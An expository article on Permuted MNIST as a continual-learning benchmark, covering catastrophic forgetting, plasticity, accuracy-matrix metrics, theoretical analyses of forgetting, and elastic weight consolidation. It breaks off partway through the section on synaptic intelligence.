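# Permuted MNIST as a Test of Continual Learning: What It Measures, Its Critics and the Alternatives

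## What continual learning is and how Permuted MNIST tests it

Permuted MNIST tests continual learning, which means learning from a sequence of tasks or from changing data, without full access to earlier data, while staying good at old tasks and able to learn new ones. It uses MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. To make each task, researchers pick a new random order and rearrange the pixels of every image in that order. A neural network then learns to identify the digits in one task after another. The test dates from 2013 and takes little compute, and researchers still use it for two different purposes. *Theoretical Foundations of Continual Learning via Drift-Plus-Penalty* (2026) uses it as one of its tests of forgetting, while Kong and Sutton (2026), in *Plasticity of Growing and Elastic Neural Networks in Online Continual Learning*, use it to test whether a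 network can keep learning.

### Networks, training and forgetting

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. For MNIST, the first list holds the brightness of each of the image's 784 pixels. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of adjustable numbers called weights, adds a constant to each result, and then applies a simple fixed function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*, write this as z = Wx + b followed by h = f(z), where x is the input, W holds the weights, b holds the constants and h is the output. The last layer produces ten scores, one per digit, and the digit with the highest score is the network's answer.

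Training starts from small random weights. The network receives an image and scores each possible label, and a loss function measures how far those scores are from the correct label as a single number, the loss. Gradient descent calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. After many thousands of these steps, the network can read digits. Researchers also hold back a test set of images that the network never trains on, because it could do well on its training images by memorising them. Test accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly. With ten digits, guessing gives about 10 per cent.

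When a network trained on one task moves to a second, gradient descent lowers the loss on the second task alone, so the weights drift away from values that suited the first. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) reports that Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues speculated in 1986 that the resulting forgetting might be mild, since the many small weight changes could largely cancel out in their effect on earlier tasks. But experiments by McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and by Ratcliff in 1990 showed that even a little training on new data made simple networks lose most of what they had learned. McCloskey and Cohen called this forgetting "catastrophic" because people forget much less. Catastrophic forgetting now means a sharp loss of performance on earlier tasks caused by training on later ones. The same network can learn both tasks if their examples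 are mixed together during training, so the forgetting is not caused by a lack of capacity.

Mixing, however, requires the old data, which in continual learning are gone or scarce. In *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, Farquhar and Gal (2018) give the example of a diagnostic system that one hospital trains and a second refines, where the first hospital's patient records may not leave the building. In their formal definition, the data fall into separate sets D₁, D₂, …, D_T, each drawn from its own distribution. A single model trains on each set in sequence, without deliberately going back, and the aim is for it to predict well on data from any of them. When the old data are still available, the usual remedy is to discard the network and train a new one on everything. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) point out in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*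 that this may cost millions of dollars each time for a large language model.

### Retention and plasticity

A continual learner needs both retention, which is how well it still performs on earlier tasks after later training, and plasticity, which is its ability to learn something new. A network that never forgot anything could therefore still be a poor continual learner. Dohare and colleagues found that standard networks trained on long sequences of tasks gradually became worse at learning each new one, a decline they call loss of plasticity. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes catastrophic forgetting as later learning interfering with earlier tasks, and loss of plasticity as earlier learning interfering with later ones.

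*An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (Sodhani, Faramarzi and colleagues, 2022) lists four things that may happen when a network starts on its next task: it learns the new task but loses the old ones, keeps the old ones but fails to learn the new one, learns the new one and keeps the old ones, or does neither. Van de Ven and colleagues illustrate the first two outcomes with a network that scores 0 per cent on the first task and 100 per cent on the second, which has the same average as one that scores 100 per cent on the first and 0 per cent on the second.

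An attempt to prevent forgetting can easily make a network too rigid to learn new tasks. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) used Permuted MNIST to test a penalty that held every weight near its old value with equal force. The network kept much more of the first task than it did with plain training, but it could not learn the second properly because the penalty left little spare capacity. The paper's own method, elastic weight consolidation, instead holds each weight with a force proportional to its estimated importance for earlier tasks.

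Ideally, a continual learner avoids interference between tasks and also uses what it learns on one task to do better on others, which is called transfer. Forward transfer helps with later tasks. For example, someone who plays the piano will usually pick up the violin faster. If the violin lessons also improve the piano playing, that is backward transfer, which is rarer. Van de Ven and colleagues note that it has been especially hard to achieve in artificial networks.

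### Building the test

MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each a grid of 28 by 28 greyscale pixels. To make a task, a researcher draws a random permutation π of the numbers 1 to 784 and uses it to rearrange the pixels in every image. Position k of the new image receives the pixel from position π(k) of the old one. If the permutation moves the upper-left pixel to the lower right in one image, it does the same in all 70,000. The labels do not change, so a shuffled 7 is still labelled 7, though a person would see only scattered grey dots. There are about 10¹⁹³⁰ possible permutations, so the number of possible tasks is practically unlimited.

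The network trains on the first task for a fixed time or number of images. Then the researcher withdraws that task's training data and moves to the second permutation, and so on. After each task, the researcher measures test accuracy on every task so far, using test images shuffled the same way as that task's training images. In the usual version, all tasks share one output head, the ten output units that give the answer, and the network receives no information about which permutation was applied to an image.

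Because every permutation is random, the tasks should be equally hard for a network whose architecture doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours, which makes the scores easy to interpret. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019) trains on three permutations and treats the gap between final accuracy on the first and on the third as a direct measure of forgetting. If the first task were harder, the gap would also reflect that difference in difficulty.

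Permuted MNIST refers to many different set-ups. Goodfellow and colleagues used two permutations in the original experiment. Farquhar and Gal describe a ten-task version whose first task is unshuffled MNIST. Other versions have 20 tasks of 1,000 training images each, or 800 tasks of 60,000. Some let the network train on each task's images many times, others only once. Accuracies from different papers are therefore comparable only if the number of tasks, the amount of training and the size of the network are similar.

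The similarly named "permuted sequential MNIST", which appears in *A Simple Way to Initialize Recurrent Networks of Rectified Linear Units* (2015), is a different test with only one task. A recurrent network, which carries an internal state from step to step, receives the 784 pixels of an image one at a time, in the same shuffled order for every image. The task is difficult because the network must link pixels that arrive hundreds of steps apart.

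### The accuracy matrix

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed a way of recording results that later work still follows. For example, *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) applies the same formulas to language models. After training on each task, the researcher tests the network on all T tasks and records the results as a row of a matrix R. The entry R(i,j) is the test accuracy on task j after training on task i. The diagonal entries, R(i,i), give the accuracy on each task just after the network has learned it. Entries below the diagonal are for earlier tasks, and entries above it are for tasks still to come.

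Two summary scores follow. Average accuracy is the mean of the last row:

average accuracy = [R(T,1) + R(T,2) + … + R(T,T)] / T

Backward transfer compares the last row with the diagonal, leaving out the final task because nothing came after it:

backward transfer = {[R(T,1) − R(1,1)] + … + [R(T,T−1) − R(T−1,T−1)]} / (T − 1)

A negative value means that later training harmed earlier tasks, and a large negative value is catastrophic forgetting.

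Take an invented example with three permutations, in per cent:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 97 | 10 | 10 |
| After training on task 2 | 92 | 97 | 10 |
| After training on task 3 | 84 | 91 | 97 |

The accuracies of 97 per cent are realistic, because *Synaptic metaplasticity in binarized neural networks* reports 97.4 per cent for a network trained on one task alone. Average accuracy is (84 + 91 + 97) / 3, or 90.7 per cent. Accuracy fell by 13 points on the first task and 6 on the second, so backward transfer is (−13 − 6) / 2, or −9.5 points.

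If learning accuracy is the mean of the diagonal, then average accuracy equals learning accuracy plus (T − 1)/T times backward transfer, which here gives 97 − (2/3 × 9.5) = 90.7. Average accuracy therefore combines how well the network learned with how much it forgot, so very different networks can have the same score. A second network that forgot nothing but learned each task less well than the last, with accuracies of 97, 90 and 85 per cent, would also have an average accuracy of 90.7, with zero backward transfer. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato advise that when two models have similar average accuracy, the one with larger backward and forward transfer is preferable. If forward transfer is equal, then by that rule the second network is better, even though its plasticity is visibly failing and a longer sequence would probably make the problem more obvious.

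Their appendix contains a real matrix for 20 permutations, from a small network trained with no protection against forgetting. The network reached roughly 80 per cent accuracy on each new task, so it had no obvious trouble learning within 20 tasks, but it forgot earlier ones. Accuracy on the second task fell from 79 per cent just after the network learned it to 29 per cent after the nineteenth task. At the end of the sequence, average accuracy was 60 per cent and backward transfer was about −20 points.

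The decline was also uneven. Accuracy on the first task fell from 78 per cent to 52 after the fourth task, then rose to 63 after the fifth. Accuracy on the third task rose slightly above its starting level before it fell. Because of such changes, some researchers, including Smith, Kuhlmann and colleagues (2026) in *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning*, measure forgetting as the drop from a task's best accuracy at any point. A matrix with one row per task can also miss losses that occur and are recovered while a task is in progress. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out this weakness of testing only at the end of each task. Testing more often, which adds rows, reduces the problem.

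Forward transfer is a network's accuracy on a task just before training on it, minus an untrained network's accuracy on the same task, averaged over all tasks but the first. In the 20-permutation experiment it was less than one point, as expected, since learning one permutation does not enable a network to classify images under the next without training. The formula does not measure whether learning earlier permutations helps a network learn the next one faster. Kong and Sutton consider this possible, because the tasks share their label structure and some statistical patterns in the input.

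### Online accuracy

Researchers who care mainly about plasticity use a different score. In their set-up the images of a task arrive one by one. The network first gives its answer and only then adjusts its weights on that image. Online accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly at this first meeting:

online accuracy on a task = correct first answers / number of images in the task

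The network classifies each image before training on it, so no separate test set is needed. If it gets 8,500 of a task's 10,000 images right, it scores 85 per cent. Learning faster raises the score, because early mistakes on a new permutation count as much as later successes.

Online accuracy does not measure performance on old tasks. If a network's weights were reset to new random values at every change of task, it would start each permutation in the same condition as the first, and its online accuracy would stay level throughout the sequence. Yet it would retain nothing from earlier tasks. After three tasks, the final row of its accuracy matrix would be about 10, 10 and 97, giving an average accuracy of 39 per cent and a backward transfer of −87 points. A network frozen after its first task would retain that task perfectly, but its online accuracy on every new task would be near 10 per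 cent.

Researchers score long Permuted MNIST, which has hundreds of permutations, by online accuracy. A decline in online accuracy from task to task indicates loss of plasticity. For the shorter versions, which mostly test retention, they use average accuracy and backward transfer. A good result on the long version therefore doesn't guarantee a good result on the shorter ones, or vice versa.

Another concern is the shuffling, which Farquhar and Gal compare to randomly rewiring every sensor on a Mars rover each time the terrain changes, something no real rover has to face. We therefore need to ask what Permuted MNIST measures, whether that represents continual learning, and what test could be better.

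## What shuffling the pixels changes and what it leaves the same

Shuffling sends each pixel's brightness to a different input of the network and changes nothing else about the image. A network that has learned one pixel order could therefore handle any other with the right change to only its first layer.

### Reordering the first-layer weights

We can write a permutation as a matrix P, a table with 784 rows and 784 columns that has a single 1 in every row and column and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying an image x by P gives the shuffled image Px. The transpose Pᵀ, which is P with its rows and columns swapped, undoes the shuffle, so PᵀPx = x. Suppose the first layer computes Wx + b from the original image. A layer with the weights WPᵀ and the same constants b then computes from the shuffled image

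(WPᵀ)(Px) + b = W(PᵀP)x + b = Wx + b

The result is identical, so the later layers receive the same input as before and can stay unchanged. WPᵀ is W with its columns reordered.

A four-pixel image, x = (3, 0, 2, 1), becomes (2, 3, 1, 0) under a permutation that fills the new positions, in order, from old positions 3, 1, 4 and 2. A unit with weights (1, −1, 2, 0) gives 3 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 7 for the original image. If its weights are shuffled in the same way as the pixels, they become (2, 1, 0, −1), and the unit gives 4 + 3 + 0 + 0 = 7 for the shuffled image. The old weights would give 2 − 3 + 2 + 0 = 1 for that image. But the new weights give 6 + 0 + 0 − 1 = 5 for the original image instead of 7, so changing the weights to fit the new task harms performance on the old one.

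No compromise between the two sets of weights lets a unit detect the same pen stroke in both orders. To give the same value for both orders of every possible image, the unit must have the same weight at each pixel's old and new positions. In the four-pixel example, pixel 1 moves to position 2, pixel 2 to position 4, pixel 4 to position 3 and pixel 3 to position 1. These moves form a loop, so all four weights must be equal and the unit can measure only total brightness. A random permutation of 784 pixels contains about seven such loops on average, so a unit that served both orders could have only about seven different weights, far too few to detect a pen stroke.

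A network can still learn both tasks by using some units for one pixel order and some for the other. But every image reaches all the units, so those tuned to the wrong order also respond, with meaningless values, and the later layers have to classify the image correctly despite them. Gradient descent isn't designed to produce this arrangement, because it lowers only the loss on the current task.

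### Equal difficulty and lost neighbourhoods

The same algebra explains why all permutations are equally hard for a fully connected network, in which every first-layer unit receives every pixel. Suppose one copy of a network starts with first-layer weights W and trains on the original images, while another starts with WPᵀ and trains on the shuffled ones. Their outputs and losses match, so gradient descent changes corresponding weights by the same amount, and the copies stay matched throughout training. When the random starting weights follow the same distribution for every pixel, WPᵀ is as likely a starting point as W, so no permutation is harder than another on average. *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (2019) reports almost identical accuracy for a fully connected network on natural and shuffled MNIST at every stage of training.

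This argument covers a network with fresh random weights. A new permutation might be harder to learn for a network that has already trained on others, and *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2025) examines why. The paper analyses an extremely wide network, simplified so that the set of units active for each image never changes. Learning in such a network depends on a kernel, which measures how strongly a training step on one image changes the network's output for another. Shuffling both images in the same way leaves the kernel's value unchanged. The paper concludes that when a network gets worse at learning new permutations, the cause is the effect of earlier training on the network, since the permutations do not get harder.

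Unlike fully connected networks, convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, depend on how the pixels are arranged. A convolutional layer applies one small set of weights to every patch of neighbouring pixels, so it relies on neighbouring pixels being related. Shuffling scatters related pixels, and the layer cannot compensate by reordering its weights because it has no separate weight for each of the 784 positions. In the 2019 comparison, a convolutional network reached 99.5 per cent on natural MNIST but learned more slowly and stayed less accurate on shuffled images, where the fully connected network was more accurate throughout training. For this reason, most work on Permuted MNIST uses fully connected networks, and a score on the test is poor evidence about architectures built for images.

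Shuffling the pixels doesn't change the labels or the share of images with each label, so each of the ten outputs stands for the same digit throughout the sequence. The distance between any two images in a task also stays the same, so telling digits apart within a task is the same problem as it was before the shuffle. But a new permutation removes the correspondence between the inputs of one task and those of the next.

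### The question behind the first experiment

Goodfellow and colleagues chose the permutation because it combines a familiar problem with unfamiliar inputs. Their study followed *Compete to Compute*, also from 2013, in which Srivastava, Masci and colleagues trained networks on the digits 0 to 4 and then on 5 to 9, with a separate output layer for each group. They were testing "local winner-take-all" networks, in which only the strongest unit in each small block passes on its value. After training on the second group, the error on the first was 6 per cent for these networks, 17 per cent for networks of rectified linear units (which replace negative values with zero) and 58 per cent for networks of sigmoid units (which squash values into the range from 0 to 1). Before that training, the error had been under 2 per cent for all three. Srivastava and colleagues did not shuffle pixels between tasks.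 Their paper does include a result on "permutation invariant MNIST", but this phrase only means that the network makes no use of the image's two-dimensional layout.

Goodfellow and colleagues objected that this experiment had used one pair of tasks, one training algorithm and one choice of settings, so nobody could tell how far the ranking would generalize. They tried three pairs of tasks. The first was two pixel permutations of MNIST, which are the same problem in different input formats. The second was two similar tasks, classifying reviews of two categories of Amazon products as positive or negative. The third was two dissimilar tasks, classifying Amazon reviews and classifying MNIST digits.

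They compared the permuted pair to learning Italian after Spanish, two languages with similar grammar but different words. A learner who already has the concept of the second person of "to be" needs only to attach the Italian "sei" to it, while keeping its link to the Spanish "eres". Learning could go wrong if the learner kept the concept but lost the Spanish word, or if the neurons that had handled verb conjugation came to be used for something else. Similarly, a network that reads digits may have units that detect pen strokes and others that combine strokes into digits. Under a new permutation, it should ideally connect new sets of pixels to its existing stroke concepts without erasing the old connections. The experiment therefore tested whether networks reuse high-level concepts, as well as how much they forget.

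Goodfellow and colleagues tested four types of unit: sigmoid, rectified linear, winner-take-all and maxout, which outputs the largest of several weighted sums. They trained networks of each type with plain gradient descent and with dropout, which switches off a random selection of units, typically half of those in the hidden layers, each time the network receives an example. For each of these eight methods, they trained 25 networks with two hidden layers and randomly chosen settings, such as layer sizes and learning rates, for a total of 200 networks per pair of tasks. They continued training on the second task until the combined error on held-out examples of both tasks had not improved for 100 passes through the data. This rule uses examples of the first task, which a continual learner would not normally have. For each method, they then plotted the lowest error on the second task that any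 of its networks had achieved at each level of error on the first.

Dropout improved the results for every type of unit on all three pairs, giving the best accuracy on the old task, the best on the new task and the best compromises between them. This may be partly because dropout makes larger networks practical, and on the permuted pair it never reduced the size of the best network. But on the dissimilar pair it usually made the best network smaller and still helped, so it must have another benefit too. The ranking of the unit types changed from pair to pair. With plain gradient descent on the permuted pair, winner-take-all units lost the advantage they had in the earlier experiment and were worse than all other types except sigmoid units for most of the range.

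The best networks did well on both permutations, but Goodfellow and colleagues doubted that these networks had reused their stroke concepts. Reuse would have required large changes in the first layer, as the reordering argument shows. The researchers displayed the best network's first-layer weights as images and saw no noticeable change in what the units appeared to detect. They inferred that the higher layers had adapted to a nearly arbitrary mixture of the reordered pixels. The evidence is weak because they judged only one network, by eye. Their wording also literally compares the weights at the end of the first task with those at the start of training on the second, which would be identical in any case, but they presumably meant the end of that training.

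Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) gave firmer evidence in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* that networks do not reuse concepts across permutations. They froze a trained network and, for each task, learned a mask that switched off every weight the task did not need. They then counted the weights that two tasks shared. On a sequence of permutations, sharing rose when a layer ran out of unused weights, which happened first in the last layer because it is the smallest. If the networks had been reusing concepts, they would have shared weights in the later layers from the start.

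A simpler experiment in the same paper supports the same conclusion. A network trained to add two pairs of numbers, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair, learned two adding mechanisms, although one would have been enough. After Csordás and colleagues removed all the weights needed for the first pair, a fully connected network still added the second pair correctly 94 per cent of the time. They suggest that routing data to an existing mechanism is hard to learn because the same weights have to do both the routing and the computing. Permuted MNIST poses this kind of routing problem. We cannot tell from average accuracy whether a network solved it by reuse, because a network that learns every permutation separately may score just as well.

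### How much forgetting theory predicts

If networks treat each permutation as a new problem, how badly should one interfere with another? Most theoretical work on this uses linear regression, in which the model's answer is a weighted sum w·x and training minimises the squared error. The mechanism is already visible with one example per task. Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ both have length 1, and let the correct answer be y for both. Starting from zero, gradient descent on the first task arrives at w = yx₁. Training on the second task then adds the multiple of x₂ that makes the second answer correct. If c = x₁·x₂ is the overlap between the inputs, the first answer is now wrong by yc(1 − c), and the squared error is

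forgetting = y²c²(1 − c)²

The correction doesn't change the first answer if the inputs have no overlap, and no correction is needed if they overlap completely, because the inputs are then the same. Forgetting is greatest when the overlap c is 1/2, where it equals y²/16.

*Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks* (Goldfarb and Hand, 2022) extends this to many examples. The second task is a random rotation of the first. The rotation turns the high-dimensional space in which each image is a point, not the picture itself. Like a permutation, it preserves all lengths and angles, but it is easier to analyse because it spreads every direction evenly, whereas a permutation only swaps one single-pixel direction for another. Goldfarb and Hand saw the same behaviour when they repeated their simulation with permutations.

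They assume that each example is a noisy view, through p measured features, of a smaller number d of hidden quantities that fully determine the answer. There are n examples per task, with n at least d and p at least 17n, and the model fits each task exactly. With high probability, training on the second task then raises the error on the first by at most

(66√(n/p) + 12/(pγ)) × E₀

where γ measures how strong the signal is compared with the noise, and E₀ is the error of a model that always answers zero. Forgetting therefore vanishes as the number of features per example grows, because random rotations in a large space place the two tasks almost at right angles. The formula is useful for this trend and not for its numbers. Its first term falls below E₀ only when there are more than 4,356 features per example, while in the simulation, with 100 examples, forgetting was already shrinking at fewer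 than 2,000 features.

Goldfarb and Hand also trained networks on ten MNIST permutations, with two hidden layers of 400 to 3,600 units each. Widening an ordinary network produced a significant part of the accuracy gain achieved by methods designed to prevent forgetting. The comparison with those methods is confounded because only the ordinary networks used dropout, which itself reduces forgetting. Comparing ordinary networks of different widths avoids this problem, since they all used dropout.

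*The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, by Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues (2024), replaces the upper bound with an exact formula and allows the rotation to affect only some of the dimensions. Let α be the share of dimensions that it affects, so that α = 0 leaves the task unchanged and α = 1 corresponds to a full shuffle. Let β = 1 − d/p, where d is now the number of independent directions in the data and p the number of weights, so that β is close to 1 for a model much larger than its data require. The first task can be any data that a linear model fits exactly. Averaged over random rotations, and for the worst such data, forgetting in suitably scaled units is

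α[2 + β(α³ − 6α² + 11α − 8) + β²(−5α³ + 22α² − 30α + 12) + β³(5α³ − 18α² + 20α − 6)]

plus a correction that shrinks in proportion to 1/p. For a very large model (β = 1) this reduces to α²(1 − α)², which is the one-example formula with an overlap of 1 − α. For a model only just large enough (β = 0) it reduces to 2α. Leaving out the small correction, the formula gives these values:

| Share of the model's dimensions that the data occupy (d/p) | Quarter rotated | Half rotated | Fully rotated |
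|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

In the smallest model, the most different tasks cause the most forgetting, but in the largest, fully rotated tasks cause less forgetting than partially rotated ones. Enlarging the model from the second row to the third cuts forgetting about twelvefold for fully rotated tasks but hardly changes it for half-rotated ones. By this account, a full permutation is one of the easier cases for a large network.

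The result also resolves a disagreement with a 2022 analysis by Evron and others, which found that tasks of intermediate similarity always interfere most. That analysis covered two fixed tasks at a known angle, whereas the angle produced by a random rotation depends on the size of the space. It averages about 45 degrees in a very small space, where interference is greatest, and is close to 90 degrees in a very large one.

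To test whether real networks behave this way, Goldfarb and colleagues shuffled only a central square of each MNIST image. With 400 units per hidden layer, forgetting was worst when the square was between 16 and 24 pixels wide, and milder when it covered the whole 28-pixel-wide image. With 20 units, the peak was less pronounced, and a full shuffle caused about as much forgetting as a partial one. These results point in the same direction as the theory, though the theory covers only linear models and two tasks, and it doesn't measure model size by network width.

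Depth matters too. Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, analyse very wide networks with several layers and one output head for all tasks. In a simplified version of their theory, the error on the first task's training data after the second task is

forgetting = 2(relevant-feature similarity − rule similarity)

Relevant-feature similarity measures how much the tasks rely on the same features inside the network, and rule similarity measures how much they map those features to the same outputs. Interference is therefore greatest when tasks use the same features in conflicting ways. The formula accurately predicted forgetting on sequences made from MNIST and three other image collections. Deeper networks forgot less after one new task. But when only 5 to 15 per cent of the pixels moved, their forgetting kept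 increasing for longer, so the eventual loss depended much less on depth.

Shan and colleagues found that forgetting increased steadily with the share of pixels shuffled, whereas the 400-unit networks did worst at an intermediate level. Shan and colleagues measured training error in very wide networks, while the other study measured test error in networks of ordinary width. Which pixels are shuffled may also matter. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the image, so shuffling a central square keeps the ink within the same set of inputs, while a full shuffle moves much of it to inputs that were previously blank. The relation between similarity and forgetting therefore depends on the set-up. *Disentangling and Mitigating the Impact of Task Similarity for Continual Learning* (2024) varied the similarity of inputs and of outputs separately in a modified Permuted MNIST, and found that neither transfer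 nor retention simply rose or fell with similarity.

*Toward Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Nguyen, Achille and colleagues, 2019) found that, on tasks other than pixel permutations, the total difficulty of the tasks strongly predicted the final error of some leading methods, while the dissimilarity of consecutive tasks was uncorrelated or even negatively correlated with it. Permuted MNIST holds difficulty constant, so it leaves out the factor that mattered most in those experiments.

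The theory is less complete for longer sequences. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) proves that for linear models and tasks in random order, average forgetting after k tasks is at most proportional to 1/(k − 1)^¼, even if no task repeats. The proof assumes that one set of weights can solve every task exactly. Random permutations make this assumption harder to satisfy, because each new one adds constraints on the same limited number of weights.

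### Noise that helps on rotated digits only

Theories based on overlap treat a shuffled image as a point in space, whether or not it still looks like a digit, but a recent experiment suggests that the resemblance can matter. *A Noise Optimum in Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning* (Howe, 2026) examines a training rule that adds random noise to the weights and pulls them back towards the values they had after earlier tasks, with a stronger pull when there is more noise. On Split MNIST, which divides the ten digits into groups, a moderate amount of noise raised the retention score by 0.095 compared with no noise, and more noise lowered it again. Most of the gain came from linking the pull to the noise, since noise with a fixed pull gave no benefit.

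On ten permutations, any added noise reduced retention. This could have been because permutations cause a different amount of forgetting from the other tests, so Howe compared them with Rotated MNIST, whose tasks turn the upright digits by different angles. With steps of 8 degrees, retention without noise was 0.63, close to the 0.62 on permutations. Noise still helped on the rotated digits but not on the permuted ones, though the gain was only 0.009 (confidence interval 0.003 to 0.015 over 16 runs). The comparison therefore supports a difference in kind between the two tests but not a large practical benefit from noise. Howe attributes the difference to task structure, since rotated digits still share strokes and shapes while images under different permutations do not.

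Howe tested that explanation by shuffling only some of the pixels, which removes the shared structure gradually, and found no benefit from noise at any level. At the amount of noise that worked best on Split MNIST, the harm grew from 0.092 with a quarter of the pixels shuffled to 0.190 with all of them shuffled. But Howe calls the partial shuffle a "confounded instrument". The pixels that stay in place give the tasks something in common and also reduce the interference between them, so either could explain a change in the result. The experiments on network size and depth show how forgetting varies with the amount of shuffling, but they also use partly shuffled images, so they cannot separate these two causes.

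Howe also compared the directions in which consecutive tasks moved the weights, expecting the changes to be better aligned for rotated digits than for permuted ones. Alignment did not distinguish the two tests in any layer, so it remains unclear which property of the rotated digits makes the noise useful.

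## Methods that protect important weights, and their scores

Howe's training rule pulls weights back towards the values they had after earlier tasks. The idea comes from weight-protecting methods, which penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. These methods made Permuted MNIST a standard test. In 2013 Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on two permutations, and by 2017 two weight-protecting methods averaged about 97 per cent accuracy over ten permutations.

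### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

Kirkpatrick and colleagues derived elastic weight consolidation (EWC) by treating training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. Call the weights θ, the old task A and the new task B. Bayes' rule turns a prior, the probability of each setting of the weights before the data arrive, into a posterior, the probability afterwards. It can do this in two stages, with the posterior from A serving as the prior for B:

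log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) + constant

The first term on the right is the negative of the loss on task B. The second term contains everything the old data contribute, so a learner that knew this posterior exactly could delete task A's images without losing any information it needs.

Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a neural network, so EWC approximates it around θ*, the weights at the end of training on A. If training has found the most probable weights, the log-probability peaks there, and its curvature determines how fast it falls on either side. Replacing the true peak with a parabola makes the posterior a Gaussian. A full description of the curvature needs a number for every pair of weights, or about 229 billion numbers for a network with two hidden layers of 400 units. EWC keeps one number per weight, Fᵢ, and ignores how weights interact:

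log p(θ | A) ≈ −½ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)² + constant

Reversing the signs gives the loss that the network minimises while it learns B:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

The constant λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. Strict use of Bayes' rule would fix it at 1, but in practice researchers tune it.

Fᵢ is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix. To estimate it, a researcher passes images from task A through the trained network and draws a label for each from the network's predicted probabilities. The researcher then calculates how steeply the log-probability of that label changes with the weight, squares the result and averages over the images. Fᵢ is therefore large when a small change in the weight would alter the network's predictions.

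Take an invented network with two weights, both at 0 after task A, with F₁ = 4 and F₂ = 1. Let the loss on B be 2(θ₁ + θ₂ − 6)², so that B needs only the sum of the weights to be 6. With λ = 1, training on B ends as follows:

| Penalty | θ₁ | θ₂ | Rise in loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 22.5 | 0 |
| Equal (F = 4 for both weights) | 2 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| EWC | 1 | 4 | 10 | 2 |

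Without a penalty, gradient descent moves both weights equally and does the most harm to A. The equal penalty and EWC harm A by the same amount, but EWC learns B much better because it mostly changes the weight that has little effect on A. EWC can do this because many pairs of weights solve B. If B required θ₁ to be exactly 3, the network would have to do worse on one task or the other. Kirkpatrick and colleagues argue that a large network has so many solutions to each task that one probably lies close to θ*.

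### EWC on three permutations and on ten

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first trained networks with two hidden layers of 400 units on three permutations, with 20 passes through the data for each. Under plain training, the networks forgot more of the first permutation with each new task. With EWC, they learned each new permutation while staying accurate on the old ones, and avoided the rigidity of a uniform penalty, which holds all weights equally.

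They then extended the sequence to ten permutations and compared EWC with plain gradient descent plus dropout, trying 50 random combinations of settings with layers of 400 to 2,000 units. As tasks accumulated, accuracy fell steeply with dropout alone but only modestly with EWC. The paper shows these accuracies only in a plot, but *Improving and Understanding Variational Continual Learning* (Swaroop, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) lists EWC's average accuracy after ten tasks as 97 per cent, with 2,000 units per layer.

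Does EWC give each task its own weights, or do tasks share them? To find out, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network with six hidden layers of 100 units on pairs of tasks that differed only in a shuffled square at the centre of the image. They scaled each task's importances to add up to 1 and measured how far the two sets coincided. With one importance per weight, their measure reduces to

overlap = Σ √(F_A,ᵢ × F_B,ᵢ)

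The overlap between the weights important to two tasks is 0 if no weight matters to both and 1 if every weight matters equally to both. When the shuffled square was 8 by 8 pixels, or 8 per cent of the image, the overlap was high in every layer. When it was 26 by 26 pixels, or 86 per cent, the overlap was low in the early layers but still high near the output. Kirkpatrick and colleagues concluded that the network uses separate weights in the early layers, where the tasks' inputs differ, and reuses weights near the output, where the labels are the same.

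However, sharing weights does not necessarily mean sharing concepts. Csordás and colleagues found that permutations shared more weights when a layer ran out of unused ones, and layers of 100 units have few spare weights.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tested EWC's importance estimates by adding noise to the weights of a network that had learned to play an Atari game. Noise added only to weights with no estimated importance should have been harmless, but it lowered the score as much as noise added to all the weights in inverse proportion to their importance. They concluded that EWC's estimates are overconfident in treating some weights as unimportant.

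### Synaptic intelligence

EWC measures importance at a single point, after training on a task has ended. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, instead add it up during training. A step that changes weight k by δₖ changes the loss by about gₖδₖ, where gₖ is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. The sum of −gₖδₖ over all steps, called ωₖ, is the weight's contribution to the total fall in the loss. Synaptic intelligence converts this into an importance:

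Ωₖ = ωₖ / (Δₖ² + ξ)

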